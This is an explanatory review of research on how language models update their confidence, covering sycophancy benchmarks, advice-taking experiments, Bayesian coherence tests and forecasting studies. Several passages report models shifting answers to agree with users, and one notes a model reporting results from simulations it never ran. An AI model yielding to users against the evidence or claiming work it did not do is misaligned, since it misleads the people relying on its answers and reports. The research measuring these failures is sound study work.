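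Newer models are harder to talk out of correct answers. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student presents correct work on a structural engineering problem and insists that it is wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed that the work was correct in 96.5% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 in 90.5%.

A model that resists users may still weigh evidence badly. Shapira and colleagues found that system prompts meant to make models less deferential to users also made them less likely to accept answers from reliable sources, and the two effects were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). A test should also count the wrong answers that pushback corrects. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that these outnumber the right answers that models abandon, if the models have room to finish their reasoning.

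In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measure sycophancy with Bayes' rule. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome given some evidence, then tell it that either a named third party or the user believes the outcome will happen. The third party's opinion is a control, since anyone's opinion can be evidence. They define sycophancy as the extra shift in log-odds when the opinion is the user's.

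| Model | Shift from a third party's opinion | Extra shift when it is the user's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

GPT-4o mini shifted more in total than Claude Haiku 4.5, but most of its shift occurred no matter whose opinion it was given. Llama 3.2 1B shifted only when the opinion was the user's. A user might know more than a stranger, which would justify some of the extra shift but hardly justify ignoring the stranger altogether.

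Atwell and colleagues also compare each answer with the posterior that follows from the model's own prior and likelihoods. When a model had under-updated on the evidence, the user's opinion often moved its answer closer to that posterior. A model can therefore reach about the right probability by agreeing with the user.

### Why the number can matter anyway

Atwell and colleagues treat a model's probabilities as "behavioral commitments" and make no assumption about its internal states. On this view, a probability is useful if it predicts which answers are right and what the model will choose, regardless of what produces it in the model.

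The experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues offers some support. When the researchers used each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer, all ten models scored better on the hard questions than when the models decided for themselves. At high penalties, GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But abstaining every time would have scored 0, so its stated confidence was still too inflated to make answering worthwhile.

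Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, make a stronger case. They took 500 cases from each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players work out who has a hidden role. They gave each model 16 separate prompts about every case, three requesting a probability and 13 requesting a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

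They then tried to explain all 16 responses with a single hidden number per case. They required a higher number to always make a "yes" more likely, because an unrestricted number could encode any behaviour. For the most capable models, a hidden number inferred from some responses ranked the others correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. In the best models, one stated probability alone recovered over 90% of that advantage over chance.

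Some prompts described the same choice in different ways. A model could be told to act whenever the probability is above 20%, offered a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1, or told that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. All three call for the same decision. Weaker models often decided differently depending on the description, and many were more reluctant to act when the choice was presented as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions changed little with the description.

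These results seem to conflict with the mismatches above, but the studies used different models and tasks. Smolin and Wilder find that coherence rises with capability, and most of the models that Pal and colleagues tested were weaker. Smolin and Wilder also asked about facts such as a patient's illness, while Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked models whether to withhold their own answers. A strong habit of answering could prevent models from withholding. A model can also rank cases consistently but act at the wrong threshold.

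*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's decisions use information that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives a group of patients the same 30% probability of a disease but treats only some of them. If the treated patients are ill more often than the others, the model's choices used information that the stated probability didn't include. Yamin and colleagues found such information in four kinds of diagnostic task, but little of it in the strongest models.

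Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) also found causal evidence that confidence affects choices. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, they altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separates confident answers from doubtful ones. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly towards doubt, and 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards confidence. They derived this direction from token probabilities. In the four models they studied, stated confidence was only moderately correlated with token probability, and each measure helped to predict abstention. A model's choices may therefore depend on more than either measure captures.

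### A test with stakes

A tester can combine these methods with the updating test. For many claims like the one about the bridge, the tester asks the model how confident it is and, where possible, reads the token probability. In separate conversations, the tester offers the model a bet that earns 1 point if the claim is true and loses λ points if it is false. The bet is worth taking if λ is no higher than the odds of the claim, so the highest penalty the model accepts reveals its odds. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses repeated decisions in a similar way, and finds that they agree with stated probabilities better in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 than in weaker models.

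The tester then repeats everything with the archive paragraph in the prompt. With the likelihood ratio of 1/6 used earlier, the paragraph should divide the odds by 6. These are some possible results for the claim that the chatbot's year is right:

| Stated confidence, before and after | Highest penalty accepted, before and after | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 76% | 19, 3.2 | One probability lies behind both, and the evidence moved it correctly |
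| 95%, 76% | 19, 19 | The wording responds to the paragraph, but the choices ignore it |
| 95%, 95% | 19, 3.2 | The choices use the paragraph, but the wording is a habit |
| 95%, 95% | 999, 166.5 | The model started far too sure, updated correctly and wrote "95%" both times |
| 95%, 95% | 19, 19 | The model ignored the paragraph |

The first and last rows support the reply, because the number and the choices agree both times. The second and third support the sceptic. In the fourth, the choices follow Bayes' rule, but the written number is too coarse to show it. The tester can also check token probability. If it moves with the choices while the written number doesn't, the tester should use token probability instead of the written number. If all three move in unrelated ways, no single belief explains the model's behaviour.

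Even if the sceptic is right about the written number, the tester can still ask whether the model ignores evidence or starts from the wrong odds when it makes choices, as the third and fourth rows show.

A bias against betting doesn't invalidate the test. If a model accepts only half the penalty it should, the penalty it accepts would still fall by a factor of 6, from 9.5 to 1.6. But the test is uninformative if the model accepts every bet, so the tester should first check that it turns down bad bets on something simple, such as a fair coin.

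The tester also has to allow for chance differences in the model's reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then state a probability. About half the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model followed. A stated confidence from one conversation and a bet from another could therefore disagree just because the model reasoned differently, which is another reason to average over many conversations.

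## Whether models move as far as Bayes' rule says

Nobody can say exactly how far the archive paragraph should lower a chatbot's confidence, because nobody knows exactly how reliable the archive is. Some researchers avoid this problem by building tasks in which they set the strength of the evidence.

### Advice with a stated accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, gave models advice from a source with a stated accuracy. Most of their results are for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Each question named a city and offered two latitudes, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The experiment went as follows:

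1. The model chose an answer, and the researchers recorded the token probabilities of "a" and "b".
2. They converted these into calibrated confidence by temperature scaling, which the next part explains.
3. A second prompt gave the answer of another language model and its accuracy, from 50% to 100%. This advice supported the first answer, opposed it, or was blank. The prompt also either showed the model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx".
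4. The model gave a final answer, and the researchers compared its new confidence in its first choice with the posterior from Bayes' rule.

Kumaran and colleagues made up the adviser, including its answers and accuracy, which let them run all 2,000 questions under each of 36 conditions.

An adviser with accuracy a opposes a right answer with probability 1 − a and a wrong one with probability a. Opposing advice therefore has a likelihood ratio of (1 − a) / a for the model's first answer, and supporting advice has the inverse. If the model starts with 80% confidence (odds of 4) and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds should fall to 4 × 3/7, about 1.7, or 63% confidence. If the adviser agrees, confidence should rise to 90%.

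Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. For opposing advice alone, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%. Some of the changes were noise from random sampling and the different prompt, since the model still switched about 12% of the time when its answer was hidden and it received no advice. When its answer was visible, it switched only after opposing advice.

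With two options, a model that follows Bayes' rule should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The table compares the adviser's accuracy with the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time when its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switching point by Bayes' rule | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
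| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser that is right half the time on a two-option question does no better than chance, so its advice should have no effect. Gemma responded as if the adviser were right 77% of the time.

Kumaran and colleagues also divided each change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, and supporting advice 1.095 times as much. The changes are measured in percentage points, which limits how excessive the response to supporting advice can look, since a confidence of 80% can rise by only 20 points. But the imbalance remains in log-odds. For a model at 80% confidence and an adviser with 80% accuracy, the two ratios correspond to evidence sensitivities of about 3.6 and 1.2.

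The calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The prompt described the adviser as a model trained on the same dataset, so the two might well share mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Suppose both are right 80% of the time. Agreement should raise confidence to 94% if their mistakes are independent, and leave it at 80% if they always make the same ones. When they disagree, confidence should fall to 50% however much their mistakes overlap. Shared mistakes could therefore justify giving less weight to supporting advice, but not overreacting to opposing advice.

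### Why the order of the two tests matters

With two options, temperature scaling divides the model's raw log-odds by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy as closely as possible. For Gemma 3 12B the constant was 3.3, which turns a raw token probability of 99.9% into a confidence of 89%. After scaling, the ECE was 0.09 and the AUROC was 0.88.

Suppose an adviser with 80% accuracy opposes the model's answer, and the raw token probability falls from 99.9% to 91.1%.

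| Scale | Before | After | After, by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 99.9% | 91.1% | 99.6% |
| Calibrated confidence | 89.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |

In the raw numbers, the model's confidence falls 8.8 points when Bayes' rule calls for only 0.3, which looks like a huge over-update. After calibration, the update is exactly right. The model's raw scale is stretched, unlike model D's, which is compressed, and a tester who skipped calibration would mistake the stretching for a fault in how the model uses evidence. The tester could also miss a real fault. A raw fall from 99.9% to 99.6% would look exactly right, but on the calibrated scale it would be less than a third of the warranted shift in log-odds.

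Kumaran and colleagues fitted the constant to first answers and also used it for final answers, so the second prompt could have misled them if it distorted the scale differently. This is less likely because, in their control with no advice and no visible answer, final confidence differed from the Bayesian value by only 0.1 points on average.

### How one model can be stubborn and pliable

The next table gives the average difference between Gemma's final confidence in its first answer and the Bayesian value, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model was too confident.

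| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Supporting | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Opposing | −30.0 | +8.6 |

Seeing its own answer makes the model more confident in it, although the answer gives it no new information. Opposing advice also lowers the model's confidence too much. In an ordinary chat, the first answer stays in the conversation, so the model can look stubborn even though it gives opposing advice too much weight. When Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the effect of seeing the first answer, opposing advice still moved the model's confidence 2.0 times as far as it should have.

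When the advice is opposing and the answer is visible, the two errors largely cancel. A tester who ran only this condition would find the model slightly overconfident and miss both errors.

Further experiments narrowed down why the model stuck to its first answer. To test whether it was simply copying the answer it saw, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced the model's correct first answer with the wrong one. The model rejected the false answer 74.5% of the time and its real answer 8.8% of the time, so it was still reading the question. In another experiment, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model, and the effect vanished, with Gemma switching in 33.2% of cases when the answer was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden.

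Another possible explanation for the bridge case is that the chatbot repeats its year because it favours its own earlier answer, not because it ignores the archive paragraph. The tester can check this by asking the second question with the first answer deleted or attributed to someone else.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, also preferred answers they could see. GPT-4o also overreacted to opposing advice, but the researchers couldn't test this in o1-preview because they had no access to its token probabilities. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all. All of these models are now old.

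### Updates judged by the model's own likelihoods

Few real claims come with an adviser of known accuracy. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) takes the likelihood ratio from the model itself. In one example, the prompt sets up a conversation about literature, the competing claims are "My favourite author is Jane Austen" and "My favourite author is William Shakespeare", and the evidence is the speaker's preference for reading "social observers".

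They measured how probable each author's name was with and without the evidence. In separate runs, they put the author's name first and measured how probable the sentence about social observers was afterwards. This gave two numbers for each pair of authors:

expected update = log of (probability of the evidence given Austen / probability of the evidence given Shakespeare)

observed update = log of (probability of Austen / probability of Shakespeare) with the evidence, minus the same quantity without it

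Under Bayes' rule the two are equal. Comparing two authors at a time avoids having to list every author a person could name. The Bayesian coherence coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between expected and observed updates, here over 6,460 combinations of claims, evidence and conversation. Imran and colleagues tested models from five families, none of which had any training after the initial stage of learning to predict text. These are the results for six of them:

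| Model and number of parameters | Updates in the right direction | BCC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.14 billion | 64.4% | 0.477 | 0.351 |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | 67.9% | 0.595 | 0.329 |
| Llama 3, 1.2 billion | 73.8% | 0.658 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 74.7% | 0.739 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3.1 billion | 74.3% | 0.667 | 0.390 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14.8 billion | 75.8% | 0.743 | 0.482 |

Larger models had higher BCCs, and the correlation between the BCC and the logarithm of model size was 0.906. But the BCC is itself a correlation, so it doesn't measure the size of the updates. The slope of observed against expected updates does, and every slope was below 1. The largest Qwen model updated about half as much as its own likelihoods implied.

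Random error in the expected updates would lower the slope, as noise in the prior does in the log-odds regression. If all the scatter came from such errors, dividing the slope by the square of the BCC would correct for them. For the largest Qwen model, this gives 0.482 / 0.743², or 0.87, which still indicates under-updating. For the smallest GPT-2, it gives 1.5, so we can't conclude from that model's low slope that it under-updates.

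The likelihoods are also a weak point, because the probability a model gives to an exact sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning. Imran and colleagues found lower slopes where the evidence sentences were less probable, and suggest that the under-updating is related to how improbable these sentences were compared with the authors' names.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* makes a similar comparison with stated probabilities from GPT-4o and Claude, and finds that both models' posteriors match those calculated from their own priors and likelihoods. But 75.4% of GPT-4o's posteriors and 89.3% of Claude's were 95% or higher, and it takes little skill to be roughly right when the posteriors are that close to 100%.

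### Coins, films and patients

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the 1960s poker-chip experiments to conversations with language models. It tests seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all at least a generation behind today's frontier models.

In the simplest task, a model saw 100 tosses of a biased coin, one per turn, and had to predict the next toss. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after 15 heads in 20 tosses is 16/22, or 73%. The models' probabilities usually moved in the right direction. Smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved much too far towards 0% or 100%.

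The larger models may also have appeared to overshoot because of how their estimates were measured. The prompt asked for a prediction, heads or tails, and Samanta and colleagues took the token probability of heads as the model's estimate. Someone who thinks heads has a 73% chance should predict heads every time. A model that did this would put nearly all its token probability on heads, even if its belief was much less extreme. The researchers rotated the answer options to remove any preference for a position, but this doesn't correct token probabilities that are more extreme than the model's beliefs. Temperature scaling of the kind used on Gemma would have helped to distinguish this problem from a real over-update.

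In the second task, the model received descriptions of four types of film viewer and 50 ratings from a new viewer, then estimated that viewer's type and their rating of one more film. The researchers replaced film titles with neutral labels so that the model couldn't use information about the films from its training. They scored the answers by total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn the model's distribution into the Bayesian one. The table covers four of the seven models.

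| Model | Distance for the viewer's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 47.3% | 65.7% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 45.4% | 53.0% |

Larger models came closer than smaller ones to the right belief about the viewer, but their predicted ratings were further from the Bayesian ones. One possible reason is that when the correct answer is spread over several ratings, a small model's vague prediction can be closer to it than the prediction of a large model that puts nearly all the probability on one rating. Some distance was unavoidable because the Bayesian calculation used the full distribution of ratings for each type, while the models saw only averages.

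The triage task has no computable posterior, so it tests accuracy rather than the size of updates. A simulated patient described symptoms over several turns, and some patients exaggerated or played down their condition. The strongest models assigned about 80% probability to the patient's true reporting style, yet the average error in judging urgency stayed roughly flat as more messages arrived. Even with accurate patients, the models labelled between 54% and 95% of urgent cases as emergencies. The models had learned something from the messages but failed to use it when judging urgency, so a tester who looked only at the urgency labels could wrongly conclude that they had ignored the messages.

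The way evidence arrives also affects what models conclude from it. When the models replied to the patient after each message instead of just reading the symptoms, five of the seven gave a lower final probability to the correct level of urgency. On posts about social conflicts, taking part in the conversation made the models less likely to blame the person they were talking to, although the facts were the same.

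### Large updates that don't follow the evidence

Llama 3.1 70B did worse at poker. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (Ilanyan and Jain) compares 1,084 of the model's beliefs about an opponent's cards, collected during two-player games, with a Bayesian calculation that takes the opponent's actions into account. The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. It also gave "trash" hands a probability of 17% when it should have given them 66%.

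Averaging evidence sensitivity over these updates could be badly misleading. The slope from regressing the model's updates on the correct ones is their correlation multiplied by the ratio of their spreads. If the model's updates were also three to six times as spread out as the correct ones, the slope would be only about 0.2 to 0.4. The same data would then count as over-updating when judged by the size of the moves and under-updating when judged by the slope. Ilanyan and Jain describe the updates as nearly fixed in size however strong the evidence is, so the model's confidence changes when something happens in the game but hardly depends on what happened.

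The same model, Llama 3.1 70B, behaved differently in the repeated games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026). Its early updates were about the right size, with a slope near 1, but its later ones were too small. The model therefore does not consistently over-update or under-update, and a tester who measured only the first few rounds of these games would have missed the under-updating.

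### Teaching a model to update

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, improved updating by training small models to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule. In each of five rounds, the model was given three flights, recommended one, and was then told which one a simulated user preferred. Users differed in how much they cared about departure time, duration, stops and price. There were only 624 possible users, so the program could calculate the exact probability of each one after every choice.

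The researchers then tested the models on new sets of flights. They also trained versions on the users' actual choices instead of the program's guesses. The figures are accuracy after the fifth round. Chance is 33%, and the program scores 81%.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on the users' choices | Trained on the program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
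| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The untrained Gemma also scored 37% after the first round, so four more rounds of evidence had not improved its score. The program's guesses were often wrong, especially in early rounds, but they worked better as training examples than the right answers. Qiu and colleagues think the guesses train a model to stay uncertain until the evidence arrives. A right answer in the first round depends on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed, so it can't show a model how to get from the evidence to a choice.

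The improvement carried over to tasks outside the training data. Gemma's accuracy at recommending real products in a simulated web shop rose from 54% to 73%.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the models with human users, and the untrained models did well after one round but then stopped improving. The researchers attribute the good start to people's predictable preferences, such as for cheaper flights, which a model can guess without learning anything about the individual. Measuring only accuracy would have hidden the failure to update, because a good prior made up for it.

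### Newer models and written reasoning

All the results on updating so far come from models that are small, old or both, and most of those models answered without reasoning first. Qiu and colleagues left open whether their training would also help models that reason in words. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that these reasoning models can calculate a posterior almost exactly without special training.

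In a game called ProteinWorld, a model has to identify a fictional protein from the results of experiments. Each world has eight classes of protein and six experiments, with invented names so prior knowledge doesn't help. The prompt gives the prior, the properties of each class and the distribution of results for each experiment. The researchers who built the game measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian posterior, which is zero when the two match.

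None of the five open models tested was accurate without reasoning. The newer ones often picked the right protein as the most likely but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning turned on, the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 models had a divergence close to zero after any number of experiments, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

A harder version has no exact formula and requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this, but without tools it reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and its divergence fell nearly to zero.

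Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities for related events were consistent. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than at least 90%. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, the answers broke the rule being tested in more than half the scenarios, for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked about the events in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. This complicates the advice to ask for the prior and the posterior in separate conversations, because some of the difference between the two answers may not come from the evidence.

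The best evidence on frontier models comes from *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), which gave models six reports about a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being correct. In some versions, the errors in a source's three reports were independent, and in others the reports were partial or exact copies. The prompt included all of this information, so every case had an exact posterior.

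Suppose the prior is 50% and all six reports are "yes". Each report has a likelihood ratio of 65/35, or 1.86. If the reports are independent, the posterior odds are 1.86⁶, or about 41 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. If the three reports from each source are copies of one another, only two reports count and the probability is 78%.

Shao and colleagues tested whether an instruction to count each source only once helps. The instruction is wrong when the reports are independent, and following it exactly produces a mean squared error of 0.0441. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost perfectly, and their error rose by 0.0440 and 0.0441 respectively. Their error without the instruction must therefore have been close to zero, so they were updating almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

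Smaller current models did less well. With exact copies, the instruction reduced Claude Haiku 5.5's error by 0.0302, so its original error was at least that large, which corresponds to a typical gap of 17 percentage points or more. With independent reports, where the instruction was wrong, it made Haiku worse but still reduced GPT-6 Luna's error by 0.0140.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that large, advanced models often give rational answers in belief experiments that psychologists and economists first designed for people. In ProteinWorld and the task with six reports, though, the prompt contains every number needed for the calculation. Doing well on those tasks shows that a model can apply Bayes' rule, but doesn't show whether it can judge how strong the evidence in an archive paragraph is.

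*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tests reasoning models in a setting closer to real research, where they propose batches of candidates and learn how well each one performs. Extra background information helped the models little, either because they relied too much on it and ignored the data or because they overreacted to the data and neglected the background. To find out which, the researchers used a language model to estimate each model's beliefs from its written reasoning, and separately inferred them from the candidates it proposed. Both measures showed overreaction to new data in every model and on every dataset.

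## Whether updates are the right size when judged by outcomes

For most real evidence, such as the archive paragraph, a tester has no Bayesian posterior to compare a model's answer with. But a tester who has hundreds of claims like the one about the bridge and later learns which were true can check whether the claims that gained the most confidence were true more often, and how much more often.

### From shifts in confidence to a slope

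Igoe and colleagues built a test on this idea. Suppose evidence makes a model multiply its odds for a group of claims by six. If the update is the right size, the odds that those claims are true should be six times the odds for claims that started at the same confidence and stayed there.

A model might start with 40% confidence (odds of 2 to 3) in each of 200 claims. New evidence might then barely change its confidence in half of them and raise it to 80% in the other half.

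| Confidence before | Confidence after | True claims | Odds of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | about 40% | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 80% | 60 of 100 | 1.5 |

Going from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds by 6, a shift of 7.8 decibans. The odds of being true are only 2.25 times as high in the lower row as in the upper one, which is 3.5 decibans. The slope is 3.5 / 7.8, or 0.45. A slope of 1 means updates are the right size, below 1 means over-updating, and above 1 means under-updating. If this model had shifted its log-odds 0.45 times as far, it would have stopped at 60%, which matches the outcomes.

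An update can be the right size even if the starting confidence is wrong. Suppose only 20 of the 100 claims left at 40% were true, and only 60 of the 100 raised to 80%. Both confidence levels are then 20 points too high, but the odds of being true rise from 0.25 to 1.5, a factor of 6, and the slope is 1. The error split by Li and colleagues could not isolate this case because it measures changes in percentage points.

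Igoe and colleagues sort a model's shifts into five groups, from most negative to most positive, and into five groups by starting confidence. They compare each group of shifts with the group closest to zero, among claims with similar starting confidence, and fit a line through the results. The largest shifts influence the slope most.

Of the four chatbots that read the archive paragraph earlier, B (which started too sure) would have a slope of 1. C (which half-trusts the source) and D (which reports on a compressed scale) would both have a slope of 2, so this test can't distinguish them either. A, which ignores the evidence, would have no slope, because Igoe and colleagues leave out every shift of exactly zero. Those shifts make up between 1% and 68% of the total, depending on the model. The slope therefore measures only the size of the updates a model makes, and a model could ignore half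 of the useful evidence and still have a slope of 1.

### Results on biology hypotheses

Igoe and colleagues built a benchmark of 96,000 hypotheses from three fields: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need in order to grow, and which genetic variants are linked to which traits. An experiment or study tested each hypothesis directly. The model sees up to 16 related results, but not the result of that test.

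One hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. In the evidence, the drug lowers the gene's activity in a line of lung cells and raises it by a similar amount in a line of skin cells. A different drug has no clear effect on the gene in the stomach cells, and three other results are unrelated. Nobody could calculate an exact likelihood ratio for this evidence. The hidden experiment supported the hypothesis.

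To measure updates, the researchers took 256 test hypotheses from each field and asked for a probability with no evidence, then with one result, then two, and so on up to 16. The Brier scores and AUROCs below come from a larger set of 6,000 test hypotheses. The trained models are versions of Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters.

| Model | Brier score | AUROC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
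| Qwen3, untrained, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.661 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | between 0.13 and 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | between 0.13 and 0.89 |
| Qwen3, trained to state a probability | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3, trained as a classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.41 |
| 50% for every hypothesis | 0.250 | 0.500 | none |

Every model over-updated. Only the model trained to state a probability had a slope statistically compatible with 1. The untrained Qwen3's shifts were about eight times too large.

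The two frontier models scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25. The 95% intervals for their Brier scores were entirely above that value. Their probabilities were too low on average, which could come from a prior that is reasonable for ordinary biology. Only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect, and cells need the gene in only 9.7% of the pairings of a gene and a cell line. But the researchers chose the hypotheses so that half would be true. Telling models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made their rankings worse.

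Most of the frontier models' excess error came from the scale of their probabilities. When Igoe and colleagues rescaled the probabilities using known outcomes from the same field, the Brier score fell to 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.200 for Claude Opus 5. The classifier still did better, scoring 0.171 after the same rescaling.

On average, the frontier models became more confident after supporting results, less confident after opposing ones, and changed little after inconclusive ones, so they were not ignoring the evidence. Yet after all 16 results, Claude Opus 5 had moved only 1.39 decibans towards the truth on average, the least of any model tested. This is equivalent to going from 50% to 58% confidence in a true hypothesis. Its individual shifts were too large, so many of them must have cancelled out to leave such a small total.

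Some of the measured over-updating is probably noise. Each probability in this part of the study was a single sample, and random variation between samples makes shifts larger without making them more informative. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers the slope for every model that writes its answers. Sampling noise can't explain the classifier's slope of 0.41, because the classifier always gives the same number for the same input.

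Over-updating also appears in numerical forecasts. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) uses a test from economics in which a language model predicts the next two values of a series in every round, so each value gets one forecast before the latest observation and one after it. If the forecast rises by 10 and the actual value then tends to be 4 below the new forecast, the regression coefficient is −0.4. A negative coefficient means overreaction, and the paper reports significantly negative coefficients for all six kinds of series it tested. The equivalent coefficient in log-odds is the slope that Igoe and colleagues use minus 1, which is −0.59 for the classifier.

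### Accurate forecasts with badly sized updates

The classifier had the best Brier score and AUROC, but its updates were more than twice as large as the outcomes justified. A tester who relied on the Brier score would have missed this.

Part of the explanation is that a forecast can be good before any evidence arrives. On the questions about genetic variants, the classifier gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% with no evidence, and 16 results added only 5 points. It had learned from its training data which variants and traits tend to go together. On the questions about which genes cancer cells need, it started near 50% and gained 18 points.

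Igoe and colleagues also tested whether the order of the evidence matters by putting one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten results and keeping the other nine in the same order. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strong result's position made no measurable difference (−0.03 decibans). Claude Opus 5 was slightly less confident when the strong result came first, by 0.27 decibans, which is under 2 percentage points near 50%. The classifier was more confident when it came first, by 1.01 decibans, or nearly 6 points.

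In another check, they paired a supporting result with an artificial opposite of the same strength. Together, the two should shift the log-odds by the sum of their separate effects. GPT-5.6 Sol missed that sum by 0.26 decibans, Claude Opus 5 by 1.55 and the classifier by 4.16. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent model on this check but still over-updated. Such checks can show that a model combines evidence inconsistently, but a model that doubled the strength of every result would pass both checks.

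### A study that found updates too small

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, concluded the opposite, that models respond far too little to news. They collected 1,613 pairs, each with a yes-or-no question from the forecasting site Metaculus and a related news item. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10 as of the question's date, then again as of the news item's date with the headline in the prompt. The models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

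They judged each update against the change in the combined forecast of the site's users between the same dates. They didn't use outcomes because a reasonable update can look wrong afterwards. If news makes an event 70% likely and it doesn't happen, a forecaster who moved to 70% made no mistake. Igoe and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping thousands of updates, while the crowd's forecast provides a standard for each update. But the crowd can react too much or too little, and a model that disagrees with it may be right.

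The models' stated confidence moved in the same direction as the crowd's forecast, or stayed the same when the forecast did, in 22% to 35% of cases. Choosing at random between up, down and no change would give 33%. When the researchers asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time. The two larger reasoning models chose "no change" too often, while the smallest one was erratic.

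The average error doesn't show whether the shifts were too small. The mean squared difference between the model's shift and the crowd's was 0.023 to 0.027, a typical gap of about 15 or 16 percentage points. Shifts that are too small, too large or in the wrong direction all add to this error. The evidence that the model updated too little is therefore weaker than the evidence that it updated poorly.

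Several differences in design could explain why the two studies disagree:

- **What the model saw.** The crowd's forecast moved in response to everything that happened between the two dates, but the model normally saw one headline. A smaller shift could be correct. Missing news can't be the whole explanation, though, because giving the two larger reasoning models every collected headline made their agreement with the crowd worse.
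- **The response scale.** On a scale of 1 to 10, a model can't report a move from 50% to 53%. For these answers, Yuan and colleagues counted any movement by the crowd, however small, so a model that stayed at 5 was marked wrong.
- **Answers that don't change.** Yuan and colleagues count a model that stays still when the crowd moves as a failure to update. Igoe and colleagues drop unchanged answers before calculating the slope.

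The last difference could produce both findings from one model. Suppose each of ten reports warrants a shift of 1 deciban in favour of a claim, and a model ignores nine of them and shifts by 3 decibans on the other. The model under-updates overall, because its total shift is 3 decibans instead of 10. But the only shift that counts towards the slope is three times too large, so the model appears to over-update when judged by the slope.

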